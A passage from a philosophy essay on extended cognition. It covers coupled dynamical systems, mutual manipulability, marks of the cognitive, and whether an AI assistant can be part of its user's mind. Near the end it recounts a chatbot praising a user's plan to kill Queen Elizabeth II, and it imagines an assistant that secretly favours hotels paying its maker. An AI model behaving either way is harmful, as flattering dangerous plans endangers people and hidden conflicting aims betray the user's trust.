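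Froese and colleagues could reply that a thermometer doesn't affect the weather, whereas each agent's movements help to determine the sound it hears next. They don't count the outside rhythm as part of Beer's two-neuron network because the network had no influence on the rhythm. Their rule comes from the enactivist idea of operational closure, on which a process belongs to a system if it both supports and depends on some other process in that system. By that rule the two agents form one dynamical system, which seems right. They conclude that the neuron's activity consists partly of the interaction, but this is less clear, since one could equally say that the interaction causes the activity.

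The collisions make the result harder to connect with cognition. When the researchers removed them, the agents came to rest exactly on top of each other, and the complex pattern died away. Froese and colleagues take this as evidence that the mind depends on having a body. But evolution had rewarded the agents for being close, and without collisions they got as close as possible. In the recorded trial, neural activity with and without collisions was the same until the first collision, after about 175 units of time. By then the agents had already found each other. The lasting chaos therefore looks like a by-product of their bouncing rather than part of how they did the task.

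Froese and colleagues call the model extremely minimal. They didn't search systematically for other solutions, so they can't say how typical this one is, and they don't expect every pair of coupled one-variable systems to become chaotic. They say the model would apply equally well to single cells or to birds singing duets, and they accept that some activity in real brains comes mainly from the brain itself.

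A newer model gives a clearer picture of what stronger coupling does to an agent's competence. Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, studied a simulated child on a swing, which James Thorniley and Phil Husbands had designed in 2013. The child is a mass on a spring at the end of a rigid rod, and pumps the swing by moving along the line of the rod. Its nervous system is a single variable, u:

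> du/dt = φ(A tanh(ρv) − u)

Here v is the speed at which the child's body extends, φ and ρ are constants, and A is the strength of the coupling between sensing and action. If the body stops moving, u falls to zero. When A is small, the swing comes to rest. At higher values it goes back and forth steadily, and at still higher values its motion becomes chaotic and it loops over the top, too fast to control. Successful swinging thus depends on the coupling, but the child fails when the coupling is strong enough to cause chaos. Pak and colleagues then spread the neural and bodily variables out along a line and let activity diffuse between neighbouring points. This kept the swing out of chaos at coupling strengths that had previously caused it, so the agent's internal layout matters as well as the coupling.

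### A steam engine and its governor

Froese and colleagues quote with approval a bolder claim from the philosopher Anthony Chemero's *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009). Chemero argues that when an agent and its environment are nonlinearly coupled, they form a nondecomposable system, which we can't model even approximately as a set of separate parts. In that case, he says, it is not a fallacy to infer constitution from coupling.

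Wheeler examines this claim using the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. Let ω be the speed of the engine and α the angle of the arms. A standard simplified description then has two equations:

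> dω/dt = F(ω, α)
>
> d²α/dt² = (nω)² sin α cos α − (g/l) sin α − r dα/dt

F depends on the engine and its load, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, l is the length of the arms, g is gravity and r is friction at the hinges. The arm angle appears in the engine's equation because it sets the valve, and the engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms. A change in either one alters how the other behaves from then on.

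By Chemero's standard, an engine and its governor form a nondecomposable system. But Wheeler points out that we can still say the speed belongs to the engine and the arm angle to the governor. Likewise, an agent and its environment might be inseparable in Chemero's sense while only the agent's side is cognitive.

It isn't obvious, either, why linearity should make such a difference. Suppose two quantities follow the linear equations

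> dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

Suppose two variables, x and y, are linearly coupled so that each stays still or drifts steadily when the other is held fixed. When both are free to change, they oscillate forever. So a linearly coupled pair can also do something that neither member can do alone. Chemero accepts that inferring constitution from linear coupling is a fallacy. That means an ability that appears only in the coupled system isn't enough to justify the inference.

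Beer has also shown that one can learn a good deal about a nonlinearly coupled system by separating its parts. Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, discusses Beer's simulated agent with 14 neurons, which moves left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Before settling on a position, it scans the object by moving from side to side several times. Sixteen equations describe the agent and the falling object. Beer separated the 14 for the neurons from the two for the positions of agent and object, then worked out how each group affects the other. At some relative positions the sensory input pushes the agent towards the object, and at others away from it. If the agent is moving against this push and stays at those positions long enough, it turns round. If it leaves sooner, it overshoots. The scanning is a sequence of these turns and overshoots.

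Zednik treats the embodied brain and the environment as two working parts of one mechanism. This view seems more useful to supporters of extended cognition than Chemero's, because they want to count outside things as components, and a component is one part among others.

### Gestures and other self-generated inputs

Clark thinks that coupling is especially significant when a cognitive process produces some of its own inputs. Hand gestures are the main example. *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?* (Wheeler 2013) describes a 2001 experiment in which Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues asked children to memorize a list, do some mathematics and then recall the list. Children who were free to gesture during the mathematics remembered significantly more than those who weren't allowed to. Goldin-Meadow suggests that gesturing took over part of the mathematical work, leaving more of the brain free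 for the list. In a 2007 experiment, some children who couldn't solve a new kind of problem expressed a suitable strategy in gestures but not in speech. They were more likely to learn the solution in a later lesson than children who had explained their answers without gesturing.

Clark compares gesture to the exhaust in a turbocharged engine. Exhaust gas is an output, but the turbocharger uses its flow to increase the engine's power, so it is also an input the engine makes for itself. We count the whole cycle as part of how the engine generates power. Gestures, speech and written words are similarly outputs of thinking that also drive it, and Clark sees no reason to exclude them from the mechanism just because they are inputs. On this view, the partial product 2,082 in the earlier multiplication would be part of the thinking because the person wrote it down and then read it back.

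The origin of the input matters to Clark. If the rhythm of rain on a window happens to improve the pace of someone's thoughts, he considers the rain only a helpful influence. He is more inclined to speak of extended cognition if a designer has built a robot to use the rain this way. The clearest case, adapted from Daniel Dennett, is a robot that has evolved to spit water rhythmically at a metal plate on its own body for the same purpose.

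Wheeler agrees that a gesture can be an input and still be part of thought, but argues that a loop that improves thinking may contain a cognitive mechanism without being one as a whole. The brain could be doing the thinking while the gesture makes it easier, as paper does on the embedded view. A history of design doesn't make the loop cognitive either, since natural selection also designed the heart to pump blood, and the heart isn't part of cognition. Wheeler gives the same reply to Froese and colleagues, whose agents change what they hear by moving.

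To support this, Wheeler describes rowing machines that measure an athlete's movements and display the data on a screen. The rower uses the display to correct the next stroke, which produces new data. The screen helps improve the rower's body, but nobody would say that the improvement is partly located in the screen. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a bodily improvement is the *result* of training, whereas thinking is an activity. Training is a better counterpart to thinking, and it would be natural to call the screen part of the training. Still, Wheeler's main point doesn't depend on the rower. Clark has shown that a gesture can belong to a loop that helps someone think, but he hasn't yet shown that everything in the loop is cognitive.

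### Changing the part and changing the whole

Scientists routinely have to decide whether something is a component of a mechanism. The philosopher Carl Craver based a test on how neuroscientists do it, and Kaplan applied this test to extended cognition. Let ψ be the performance that we want to explain and φ the state of a candidate component. The candidate passes if ψ and φ are mutually manipulable:

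> M1: changing φ changes ψ.
>
> M2: changing ψ changes φ.

Kaplan illustrates the two conditions with research on touch. In the 1960s Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues applied vibrations to monkeys' skin and found neurons that fired in time with them, so engaging the sense of touch changed the neurons' activity (M2). In 1998 another group trained monkeys to compare the frequencies of two vibrations, then replaced one vibration with direct electrical stimulation of those neurons. The monkeys carried on as if they had felt the vibration (M1). Gravity satisfies only M1. Doubling or halving it changes how people reach for a target, but reaching doesn't change gravity. Kaplan therefore classifies gravity as a background condition, along with the wall that a gecko climbs, because the wall's surface affects the gecko's grip but the grip doesn't change the surface.

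In the block-copying experiment, people's eyes begin to move back and forth in a characteristic way when they start to copy the pattern, as M2 requires. When Ballard and colleagues made subjects keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, copying took about three times as long, as M1 requires. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are components of the mechanism behind the performance. But eye movements are bodily, and Clark's reading of the experiment also needs the blocks on the screen to be components. Changing the pattern can affect what people do, but copying the pattern doesn't change it. So if the gecko's wall is a background condition, the pattern seems to be one too.

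Kaplan could avoid this result because he has said that the test gives only a sufficient condition, so a thing may fail it and still be a component. But then failing the test can't be enough to exclude gravity or the wall either.

Chung and Choe's ball-catching agents are a better case for outside parts. Agents that could drop markers caught far more balls than similar agents that couldn't, and an agent drops markers when it does the task. The markers therefore satisfy both conditions, if we set aside that the comparison was between separately evolved agents and not the same agents before and after losing their markers. The balls satisfy only one, because their speed affects how well the agent does but the agent can't affect how they fall.

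Kaplan thinks Otto's notebook would probably pass as well, since Otto writes in it when he has something to remember. Whether it passes depends on which performance we choose. If the performance is finding the way to the museum, Otto may only read the notebook, and then M2 fails.

Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, raise a more basic objection. Craver's test requires ideal interventions, in which we change one thing to see whether it affects another, without our action reaching the second thing by a separate route. But nobody can change a whole without changing at least one of its parts at the same time. A conductor who wants a louder choir must get at least one singer to sing louder, and the choir's total volume doesn't *cause* that singer to be louder. Similarly, if eye movements are part of copying, whatever starts the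 copying must act on the whole and its parts together. An intervention with such side effects is called "fat-handed".

If the test demands ideal interventions, nothing can pass it, and not even neurons count as components of cognition. The test could be relaxed to allow interventions that affect a whole and its parts together, but we must already know what the parts are to know when the relaxed rule applies. Internalists, who deny that eye movements are part of the cognitive process, would describe fixing the gaze as an ordinary intervention on one of its causes. Baumgartner and Wilutzky add that if one action affects two things at once, their changing together is no evidence that one is part of the other. They conclude that experiments can rule out a proposed component of cognition but can never establish one. The choice has to rest on considerations such as explanatory power and simplicity.

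One reply is that the rule about separate routes was only ever meant for causes and effects. The philosopher James Woodward, who developed the notion of an ideal intervention, observes that scientists don't normally try to hold a thing's parts fixed while they change the thing. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, think that a revision of the test by Craver and two co-authors gives a better answer. The revised test divides a performance into what starts it, ψ-in, and what it produces, ψ-out. A component is then something on a causal path between them:

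> ψ-in → φ → ψ-out

In the copying task, ψ-in is the instructions, the initial arrangement of blocks and the signal to begin, and ψ-out is the subject's copying performance. Researchers can give the signal and see whether the eyes move while the copying succeeds, or restrain the eyes and see whether the copying suffers. Both are ordinary causal experiments, and neither requires acting on the whole performance at once. Kirchhoff (2017) had also argued, in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, that the test fails if it is meant to detect dependence between a whole and its parts at a single moment.

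This deals with the problem of fat-handed interventions, but many things lie between the start of a task and its end. People in the copying experiment also moved a mouse, so their hand movements pass the test. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, therefore argues that the test alone can't decide whether cognition is extended. According to Gillett and colleagues, Krickel would count something as a component only if it remains one however researchers set up the task. Subjects could have answered aloud, for example, without using their hands. Gillett and colleagues think that eye movements would plausibly remain components under such changes. But researchers could also describe the pattern to the subjects in words. Whether that would still test the same ability depends on how much detail we include when we describe the ability, which was already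 the difficulty with functional grain.

The choice of endpoints is just as important here as it was for the functionalist's schema. In the multiplication example, the paper lies between the spoken question and the spoken answer, but not between the retina and the hand. Gillett and colleagues also restore a condition that Kaplan left out, that a component must be a part of the system in space and time. They say this doesn't beg the question, because many parts of a system are not components of its mechanism. But an internalist will deny that pencil marks are part of a system that thinks.

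Gillett and colleagues consider it an advantage that the test assumes nothing about what cognition is. As a result, though, the test can't separate the cognitive components of a mechanism from the rest. In the ball-catching agent, the motors pass as easily as the markers do. To say that the markers are part of the agent's memory while the motors only move it, we would need a mark of the cognitive.

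## What would make an external part cognitive

A mark of the cognitive is a criterion for being part of a cognitive system that doesn't depend on where the part is. In *Why we still need a mark of the cognitive* (2012), Fred Adams asks what makes processes such as remembering, seeing and doing sums cognitive, and complains that cognitive science has ignored the question for far too long.

Wheeler (2015), in *The Revolution will not be Optimised*, explains why extended functionalists need a criterion for what makes something a proper part of a cognitive system. Suppose someone does a calculation with pen and paper on Monday and a similar one in their head on Thursday. Functionalism allows both to be the same kind of mental process, but it doesn't establish that they are, just as it allows Martians to have minds without establishing that Martians exist. To show that Monday's thinking took place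 partly on paper, we need the criterion and then have to find out whether the paper meets it.

In *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, Adams and Aizawa consider it radical to claim that human thinking actually extends into tools in many mundane cases of tool use. Wheeler points out that internalists also need a mark of the cognitive, because without one they have no principled reason to call the paper someone writes on a mere cause of thinking rather than part of it.

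Clark doubts that we need a mark of the cognitive and relies on everyday judgement. A 2011 remark of his, quoted in *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025), suggests why. With the notebook, much more of Otto's behaviour fits "our familiar folk psychological kinds", such as believing that the museum is on 53rd Street. We already explain people by their beliefs and desires without a definition of cognition, and Clark thinks we can explain Otto that way too.

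Everyday judgement works best for states that have everyday names. It helps less with the mechanism that finds edges in a visual scene, which most people have never heard of. It also cannot settle cases where people disagree, such as Otto's. A mark of the cognitive would be better if we could find one, but Facchin argues that no mark can meet the requirements philosophers have set for it. The main candidates all face problems, though different ones.

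### Meaning that comes from no one else

Adams and Aizawa's mark of the cognitive requires a cognitive process to involve underived content, which is meaning that a state does not get from other meaningful states or from an interpreter. The process must also work by the kinds of information-processing mechanisms that human cognitive psychology identifies.

A road sign has only derived content, since it means "no entry" because people treat it that way. A driver's thought that the road is closed means what it does without anyone interpreting it. When someone multiplies 347 by 26 on paper, the written 2,082 has only derived content, like the sign, so Adams and Aizawa locate the thinking in the brain of the person who understands the figures. The paper helps, which makes this a case of embedded cognition.

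Denying that anything has underived content leads to an infinite regress, because every representation would have to get its meaning from another. Philosophers have proposed fairly undemanding accounts of how a state could have underived content. On Fred Dretske's account, roughly, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, so no interpreter is necessary.

An account this undemanding might cover some things outside the skin. Chung and Choe's ball-catching agents dropped markers on the ground, and evolution favoured agents that used them to keep track of a ball they could no longer sense. If a function produced by selection is enough for content, such a marker arguably has underived content, since nobody had to agree on what it meant. Clark has argued that external elements can have underived content. Wheeler grants the internalist that only brains have it, but tries to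 show that extended cognition is still possible.

Clark imagines a Martian whose memory stores bit-mapped images of printed text inside its head. When the Martian needs a fact, it retrieves an image and its visual cortex interprets the text. Most of us would readily count the images as part of the Martian's memory. Yet they are images of ordinary writing, so their content is as derived as that of the entries in Otto's notebook. If the images are cognitive, a part of a cognitive system doesn't need underived content of its own.

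Adams and Aizawa reply that the images are not cognitive states. This is consistent, but it conflicts with how they explain their own condition, which requires only that "at least some components of cognitive states require some non-derived content". The Martian's memory meets this requirement because the images work together with a visual cortex whose states have non-derived content. It seems that a system made up of Otto and his notebook could meet it too.

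Wheeler concludes that underived content may be *sufficient* to make an element cognitive but isn't necessary. An element with derived content can be cognitive if it functions "systematically alongside" elements with underived content. (Radical enactivists had used underived content to argue that anyone who believes in mental representation is pushed towards internalism, and Wheeler's reply is directed mainly at them.)

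The Martian is a counterexample to the strict version of the condition, but Wheeler's version is too loose to draw a boundary, because a road sign also functions systematically alongside a driver's perceptions every time the driver passes it. To exclude the sign and include the Martian's images, we need to know how closely the parts have to work together, and we can't determine that from content.

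Adams and Aizawa could fall back on the condition about mechanisms. It would exclude the notebook, and probably the Martian's whole memory as well, which needn't show the patterns of forgetting and interference that psychologists find in people. Wheeler's objection to Rupert's appeal to memory experiments applies here too. A mark of the cognitive taken from human psychology may turn accidents of human brains into requirements for every mind.

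Wheeler also claims that the logic of the dispute gives extended cognition an advantage. Internalism requires *all* realizers of cognition to be inside the organism, while extended cognition requires only that some are outside. Wheeler compares the opponent of extended cognition to someone who denies that there are any witches. If that person's best argument failed, believers in witches would have reason to celebrate. The comparison is weak, because the failure of an argument against witches gives no reason to believe in them. Wheeler admits that the positive case for extension still has to come from the rest of the mark.

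### Parts that keep turning up together

In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Rupert (2019) tries to say how closely the parts of a cognitive system must work together. He starts from established results in psychology, such as stable patterns in how people attribute false beliefs to others and in how repetition makes a statement seem truer. These patterns persist when researchers change the materials and keep track of the person. Rupert argues that the best explanation is that each person contains at least one integrated cognitive system.

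That system can also explain how people use tools. An extended theorist still has to describe the person, the tool and their interaction, and then claims that together they form a further cognitive system, which Rupert thinks explains nothing.

Clark holds that a person has a single cognitive system, which grows and shrinks as the person recruits whatever resources suit the task. Rupert replies that successful models of cognition, including models of robots, contain a lasting architecture that is distinct from the things that come and go around it. Brooks's robots have no central controller, but Rupert thinks the drink cans and walls they encounter are clearly not part of their architecture.

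Rupert admits a catch. Whatever integrates the inner system might also turn up in a system that includes outside parts, and such a system would then be cognitive as well. So the criterion has to be neutral about location. It looks at how often mechanisms contribute to the same tasks:

1. Take the mechanisms that have distinctively contributed to some intelligent behaviour of a given person, and form every group of two or more.
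2. For each kind of task, and for every way of dividing a group in two, find the probability that one part contributes given that the other part does.
3. Rank these probabilities and look for a natural gap between high and low ones.
4. Count how often each mechanism appears in the groups above the gap.
5. Look for a gap in these counts too. The mechanisms above it make up the cognitive system.

Rupert's example is walking around obstacles. Suppose four mechanisms contribute: one detects edges, one works out distance from the difference between the two eyes' images, one works out shape from shading, and one controls movement. When the shading mechanism contributes, the edge detector almost certainly does too, so

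> P(edges | shading) ≈ 1.

But people can also cross a familiar room in the dark, using the movement mechanism with little help from vision, so P(shading | movement) is lower. These four mechanisms and one kind of task give 50 probabilities. In general, n mechanisms give 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 probabilities for each kind of task, so ten mechanisms give 57,002. Rupert intends the procedure as a definition of integration, and adds "in principle!" to the step of repeating the calculation.

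A smaller example, with invented figures and only pairs of mechanisms, illustrates what happens to tools. Suppose we observe someone on ten occasions of each kind:

| Kind of task | Vision contributes | Working memory contributes | Calculator contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| sums | 10 times | 10 times | 9 times |
| conversation | 10 times | 10 times | never |
| finding the way | 10 times | 10 times | never |

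For sums, P(calculator | vision) = 9/10 and P(vision | calculator) = 9/9. All six probabilities between pairs are at least 0.9, and each mechanism appears in four of them. For conversation and for finding the way, only the two probabilities between vision and working memory are high. Across the three kinds of task, vision and working memory each appear in 8 high probabilities and the calculator appears in 4. If we add seven more kinds of task that don't use the calculator, vision and working memory rise to 22 each while the calculator stays at 4, so a specialized tool falls further behind as the person's life becomes more varied.

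If the calculator is replaced with a phone that contributes on nine occasions out of ten in all ten kinds of task, each of the three scores 40, and the phone belongs to the system. Rupert accepts this and says that an iPhone might qualify for some people, though most outside aids are too specialized or too temporary. The remote planner that directed Spot would also score high if it helped with most of the robot's errands.

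Rupert counts this way because flexibility is central to intelligence. People switch between tasks by recombining the same mechanisms, and there is good evidence that brains work like this. Rupert (2021) later based a theory of the cognitive self on the same account.

Clark objects that the criterion might break up a mind made of separate modules that hardly interact. Rupert answers that the probabilities don't require interaction. Two people's gifts to a charity can be correlated even if the people never meet, and two isolated modules can likewise contribute to the same tasks. Felipe de Brigard objects that the brain areas people use for a task shift as they age. Rupert replies that the criterion describes a person at a particular time and doesn't require anyone to use the same mechanisms every time they do a task.

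The answer to Clark exposes the criterion to another objection. If mechanisms needn't interact, the heart should score as well as anything in the brain, because it beats during every cognitive task. Rupert can exclude it only because step 1 is limited to mechanisms that contribute "distinctively". The criterion therefore relies on that word to separate components from background conditions, which was the difficulty with Kaplan's toaster. It distinguishes lasting parts from temporary ones well, but needs help to distinguish cognitive parts from lasting background conditions such as the blood supply.

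### Processes that belong to someone

Mark Rowlands thinks that most objections to extended cognition come down to the lack of a mark. In a 2009 essay also called *The Extended Mind*, Rowlands offers one. A process is cognitive if it meets four conditions:

- It processes information, by manipulating and transforming structures that carry it.
- Its proper function is to make available information that was not available before, either to the subject or to later processing.
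- It does this by producing a representational state in the subject.
- It belongs to that subject.

Rowlands says that one can extract these conditions from plainly internalist accounts of cognition, such as David Marr's theory of vision, so critics can't object that they were designed to count notebooks as cognitive. The conditions exclude the notebook itself but include Otto's activity of opening it and turning to the page, which brings the address to where he can see it. Rowlands wants "no part of" the idea that the written sentence is one of Otto's beliefs.

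The ownership condition is meant to prevent the telephone directory and the internet from counting as parts of the mind, since they belong to nobody in the relevant sense. Rowlands calls it the hardest condition to explain and leaves the explanation to later work. Rowlands also writes "if and only if" but then describes the criterion as sufficient and not necessary. A merely sufficient condition can't exclude anything, because a process might fail it and be cognitive for some other reason. To exclude the directory, Rowlands needs the further claim that every cognitive process has an owner, which Rowlands defends elsewhere.

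### Proofs on paper

Wheeler suggests looking to artificial intelligence for a mark of the cognitive. Human psychology studies one kind of mind, while AI, as the philosopher Margaret Boden describes it, aims at a theory of "the entire range of possible minds". A mark drawn from AI should therefore be less likely to require features that are peculiar to humans.

The candidate comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1970s that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action in general. Such a system is a machine that contains physical tokens, can combine them into larger structures, and has processes that create and change those structures. A computer running a logic program is the standard example. Wheeler's more modest version covers only "certain aspects of cognition" and requires the system to be complex enough, suitably organized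 and at work within a complete cognitive architecture.

Nothing in this requires all the tokens to be in one place. In Bechtel's arrangement for doing formal proofs, the symbols are on the page and a neural network works on them. Suppose the page contains these lines:

> 1. If P then Q
> 2. If Q then R
> 3. P

Suppose a page lists "if P then Q", "if Q then R" and "P". A network trained to spot the pattern "if X then Y" together with "X" can write "Q" on the next line. "Q" and "if Q then R" then fit the same pattern, so the network writes "R". The page stores the symbols and their structure, and the network makes the changes. They form a complete symbol system for this task only when combined.

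This arrangement might also explain what philosophers call systematicity. For example, people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The usual explanation is that thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange, as a speaker rearranges words. Bechtel suggests that the rearrangeable parts may belong to language itself, and that the mechanisms that use language needn't have the same structure. If so, part of the explanation for systematicity may lie outside the head.

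Wheeler thinks this is how to establish extended cognition. He admits that if the strategy fails, extended cognition will only be a useful source of ideas for AI researchers who already accept the embedded view. But his proposal has an advantage over complementarity. If the only reason to count Bechtel's page as cognitive is that it helps, an internalist can still call it a tool. By Wheeler's mark of the cognitive, the page is part of what makes the reasoning cognitive.

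The symbol system has to work within a complete cognitive architecture, or a proof-checking program on an unattended computer would be thinking. But to apply this requirement, we must already know whether a symbol system is part of a person's architecture or merely something the person uses, and we were supposed to use the mark to decide that. An internalist can also argue that symbols may not be what makes a process cognitive, since Bechtel's network can do something as intelligent as recognizing patterns without manipulating inner symbols.

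### A person and an AI assistant

Suppose a project manager, Mara, has used the same AI assistant every working day for a year. It keeps a record of her decisions, plans her week and drafts her messages. When a supplier writes to her, Mara asks the assistant why she turned them down in the spring, reads the answer and replies.

Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, sees such partnerships as a continuation of what people have always done. Clark writes that it is our "basic nature" to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognizing this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. Psychologists call this kind of reliance cognitive offloading, which Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe as using supports such as calculators and satellite navigation to reduce the work our internal cognitive systems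 would otherwise do. This description treats the tool as outside the cognitive system, and it fits Mara's behaviour equally well.

The proposed marks of the cognitive give different results in Mara's case. For Adams and Aizawa, the text on the screen has derived content, like any written English. The model's internal states are harder to judge, because training shaped them and nobody assigned them meanings one by one. But even if those states had underived content, that wouldn't make them part of Mara's mind. It might only mean that the assistant had a mind of its own. Adams and Aizawa's condition about mechanisms would presumably exclude the assistant anyway.

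An AI assistant does much better by Rupert's criterion. In 2019 Rupert noted that people refuse to call AI systems intelligent because each does only one thing, such as playing chess or driving a car. An assistant that plans, drafts, remembers and calculates does many things, often in combination with the same parts of Mara's brain. Whether it belongs to her cognitive system depends on how much of her life involves it, so it might fall below the gap if she uses it only at work.

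Under Rowlands's conditions, asking the assistant about the supplier could be part of Mara's remembering, because the answer produces a representational state in her. If the assistant replies to the supplier while she is asleep, the reply produces no such state in her, so it does not meet the conditions.

Smart and colleagues ask what starts the external process. They built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a language model and a database of 58 of Clark's publications, and asked whether the database extends the model as the notebook extends Otto. They concluded that it doesn't, because a separate program searches the database and pastes the results into the model's prompt, whereas Otto consults his notebook himself. They think newer models that start searches themselves avoid this problem, though not all three authors agree that it matters who or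 what starts the search.

By this test, Mara's question about the supplier is like Otto's reaching for his notebook. The case is less clear when the assistant reschedules a meeting unprompted. Smart and colleagues imagine a helper called George who looks things up for Otto, and allow that George might belong to Otto's extended system if he responds to Otto's requests or anticipates what Otto needs to know. They also argue that it doesn't matter whether Mara could have remembered the reason unaided. Someone who can do a sum in their head may still do it on paper, and having the choice doesn't change what happens when they use the paper.

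### Three criteria and five predictions

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, proposes criteria designed for assistants like Mara's. An assistant stops being a model of its user and becomes part of the user's cognition when it meets all three:

- **Bidirectional adaptation.** The assistant learns how this particular user decides, and the user's thinking comes to depend on this particular assistant. Zhao suggests a minimum of six months. Taking the assistant away must do more harm than switching to an equivalent one.
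- **Functional equivalence.** In blind tests, judges can't tell its output from human output. It also copes with new situations about as well as the user does, and its internal representations preserve relations that matter to the user, such as which options the user finds similar.
- **Causal coupling.** Changing the assistant's state changes what the user goes on to think or do, and does so in a way specific to that user.

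Zhao writes the last criterion as

> P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) ≠ P(Hₜ₊₁),

where H is the state of the human, A is the state of the assistant, and "do" means that an experimenter sets A to the value a′. For example, researchers could randomly change which of Mara's past decisions the assistant brings up, and see whether her next decisions change.

These criteria exclude the notebook, the case that started the debate. Zhao classes a notebook as mere storage, at the lowest of five levels of integration, and counts it as tool use. A notebook doesn't adapt to its owner except by acquiring new entries. But Clark and Chalmers never required this, and many human memories stay unchanged for years and are still memories. Mutual adaptation may be a good sign of close integration, but it is hard to see why something would need it to be part of a mind.

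The criteria may also be too broad. A colleague who has shared an office with Mara for ten years might know how she decides, write messages in her style and influence what she does next. Mara would miss this colleague more than she would miss an equally able stranger. The colleague seems to meet all three criteria, apart from the blind tests, which nobody has reason to run on an office mate. Clark and Chalmers were willing to accept some cases like this, but most people would not count the colleague as part of Mara's mind.

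The criteria rest on the hypothesis that everything necessary to a cognitive function shows up in behaviour, at least where a system can learn the behaviour from observation. Zhao challenges critics to name an observable property that a genuine part of the mind has and the assistant lacks. If they can't, Zhao says, the distinction is "empirically empty". An embedded theorist could accept this and still not call the assistant part of Mara's mind, because if no observation separates the two descriptions, none favours the extended one.

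Zhao derives five predictions and presents them as a programme for long-term studies, without testing them in new experiments. Earlier research bears on some of them:

| Prediction | Evidence that Zhao cites |
|---|---|
| Assistants will predict users' decisions almost as well as users do | Recommendation systems come close for preferences |
| People will be unable to tell an assistant's messages from human ones | Evaluators could not reliably tell some generated text from human writing |
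| Long-term users' thinking will change to reflect the assistant | Writing with a language model shifted people's stated opinions towards its output, and the shift persisted |
| Changes in the user and in the assistant will be correlated | Work on how recommendation systems and their users change together |
| Assistants will predict stress, fatigue and mood as well as human observers do | None; Zhao calls this prediction untested |

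Zhao gives the predictions definite thresholds. If people foresee 75% of their own scheduling decisions for the next day, with a variation of 8% between individuals, an assistant has to reach 0.75 × (1 − 0.08), or 69%. None of the evidence in the table tests a whole criterion. Text that could pass for some person's writing might not pass for Mara's in particular. The opinion study didn't check whether the assistant had adapted to each user, and Zhao acknowledges that the shift might come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees.

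Apparent integration might also be a sign that people were losing skills. Zhao would tell the two apart by testing Mara and her assistant together on new problems. If they do at least as well as she once did alone, the ability has only been redistributed, but if they do worse, she has lost something. The test is useful for Mara's employer, but an embedded theorist can also expect someone with a good tool to do well.

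### Errors and aims of its own

Assistants make things up. Mara's might tell her that she rejected the supplier over late deliveries, when the real reason was price. That mistake alone doesn't disqualify the assistant from being part of her cognitive system, since human memory makes the same kind of mistake. Twin Otto's notebook also contained the wrong street, and Clark and Chalmers still counted the entry as a belief.

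Osler (2025) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that in such cases the error belongs to the whole process that spans the person and the machine. On this view, Mara misremembers *with* the assistant. Osler treats integration as a matter of degree that depends on factors such as how much the user trusts the assistant, how easy it is to reach and how personalized it is.

Clark and Chalmers required Otto to trust his notebook automatically. If Mara knows that her assistant invents things and checks what it tells her, she treats it as a source, like a newspaper. If she believes everything it tells her, it comes closer to being part of her memory. The trust condition therefore has the awkward consequence that the assistant qualifies better when she is careless. The invented reason also differs from Twin Otto's mistake in that Mara never accepted it in the past. If past acceptance is necessary, the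 reason becomes her belief only when she reads it.

Osler is mainly concerned about assistants that go along with a user's own false beliefs. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks telling a chatbot companion about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called Chail well trained and the plan viable, and Chail later went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler thinks chatbots can do this because they have two functions. They store and process information as a notebook does, but people also experience them as somebody else, whose agreement seems to confirm their beliefs. Neither a notebook nor one's own memory can offer that confirmation.

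The chatbot's agreement carried weight with Chail because it seemed to come from outside him, which is a reason to doubt that the chatbot was simply part of his mind. Osler can reply that two people who recall an event together also confirm each other's memories, and that many theorists count this as shared remembering. But shared remembering has two subjects, and extended functionalists don't say that about Otto and his notebook.

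Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin "midtended" for work that falls between intended creation, which is wholly steered from within, and a process that is simply extended. A sentence that an assistant suggests and Mara keeps might be an example, because she didn't intend to write it before she saw it, but it isn't simply someone else's.

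An assistant might also have aims that conflict with its user's. Suppose Mara asks for a quiet hotel, and the assistant favours hotels that pay its maker. Rupert's criterion would still count the assistant as part of her cognitive system if it contributed to enough of her tasks, since the probabilities don't depend on whose purposes a mechanism serves. Zhao's causal coupling would also be present, because the recommendations change what she does. Functional equivalence might fail, because the assistant would choose differently from Mara when those payments were involved.

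A conflict of aims can't be enough to exclude the assistant from Mara's mind, because people have cravings and habits that work against what they want, and we count these as part of their minds. But a craving depends on the person's own history and present state, and it may fade if she stops giving in to it. The assistant's preference for a certain hotel would disappear when the hotel stopped paying, whatever had happened to Mara. A functionalist who includes such dependencies in the description of the role can count the assistant's record of her decisions as part of her memory but exclude its choice of hotel as part of somebody else's plan.

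## The sensorimotor objection and the case of conscious experience

Mara could use her assistant by typing, talking or reading a braille display. Extended functionalists would say that the method does not affect whether the assistant's record of her decisions is part of her memory, as long as the record plays the same role. Some theorists of embodiment disagree, a dispute Clark pointed out in 2008. They hold that the details of the human body matter in themselves, so a creature with a very different body could not have a mind like ours.

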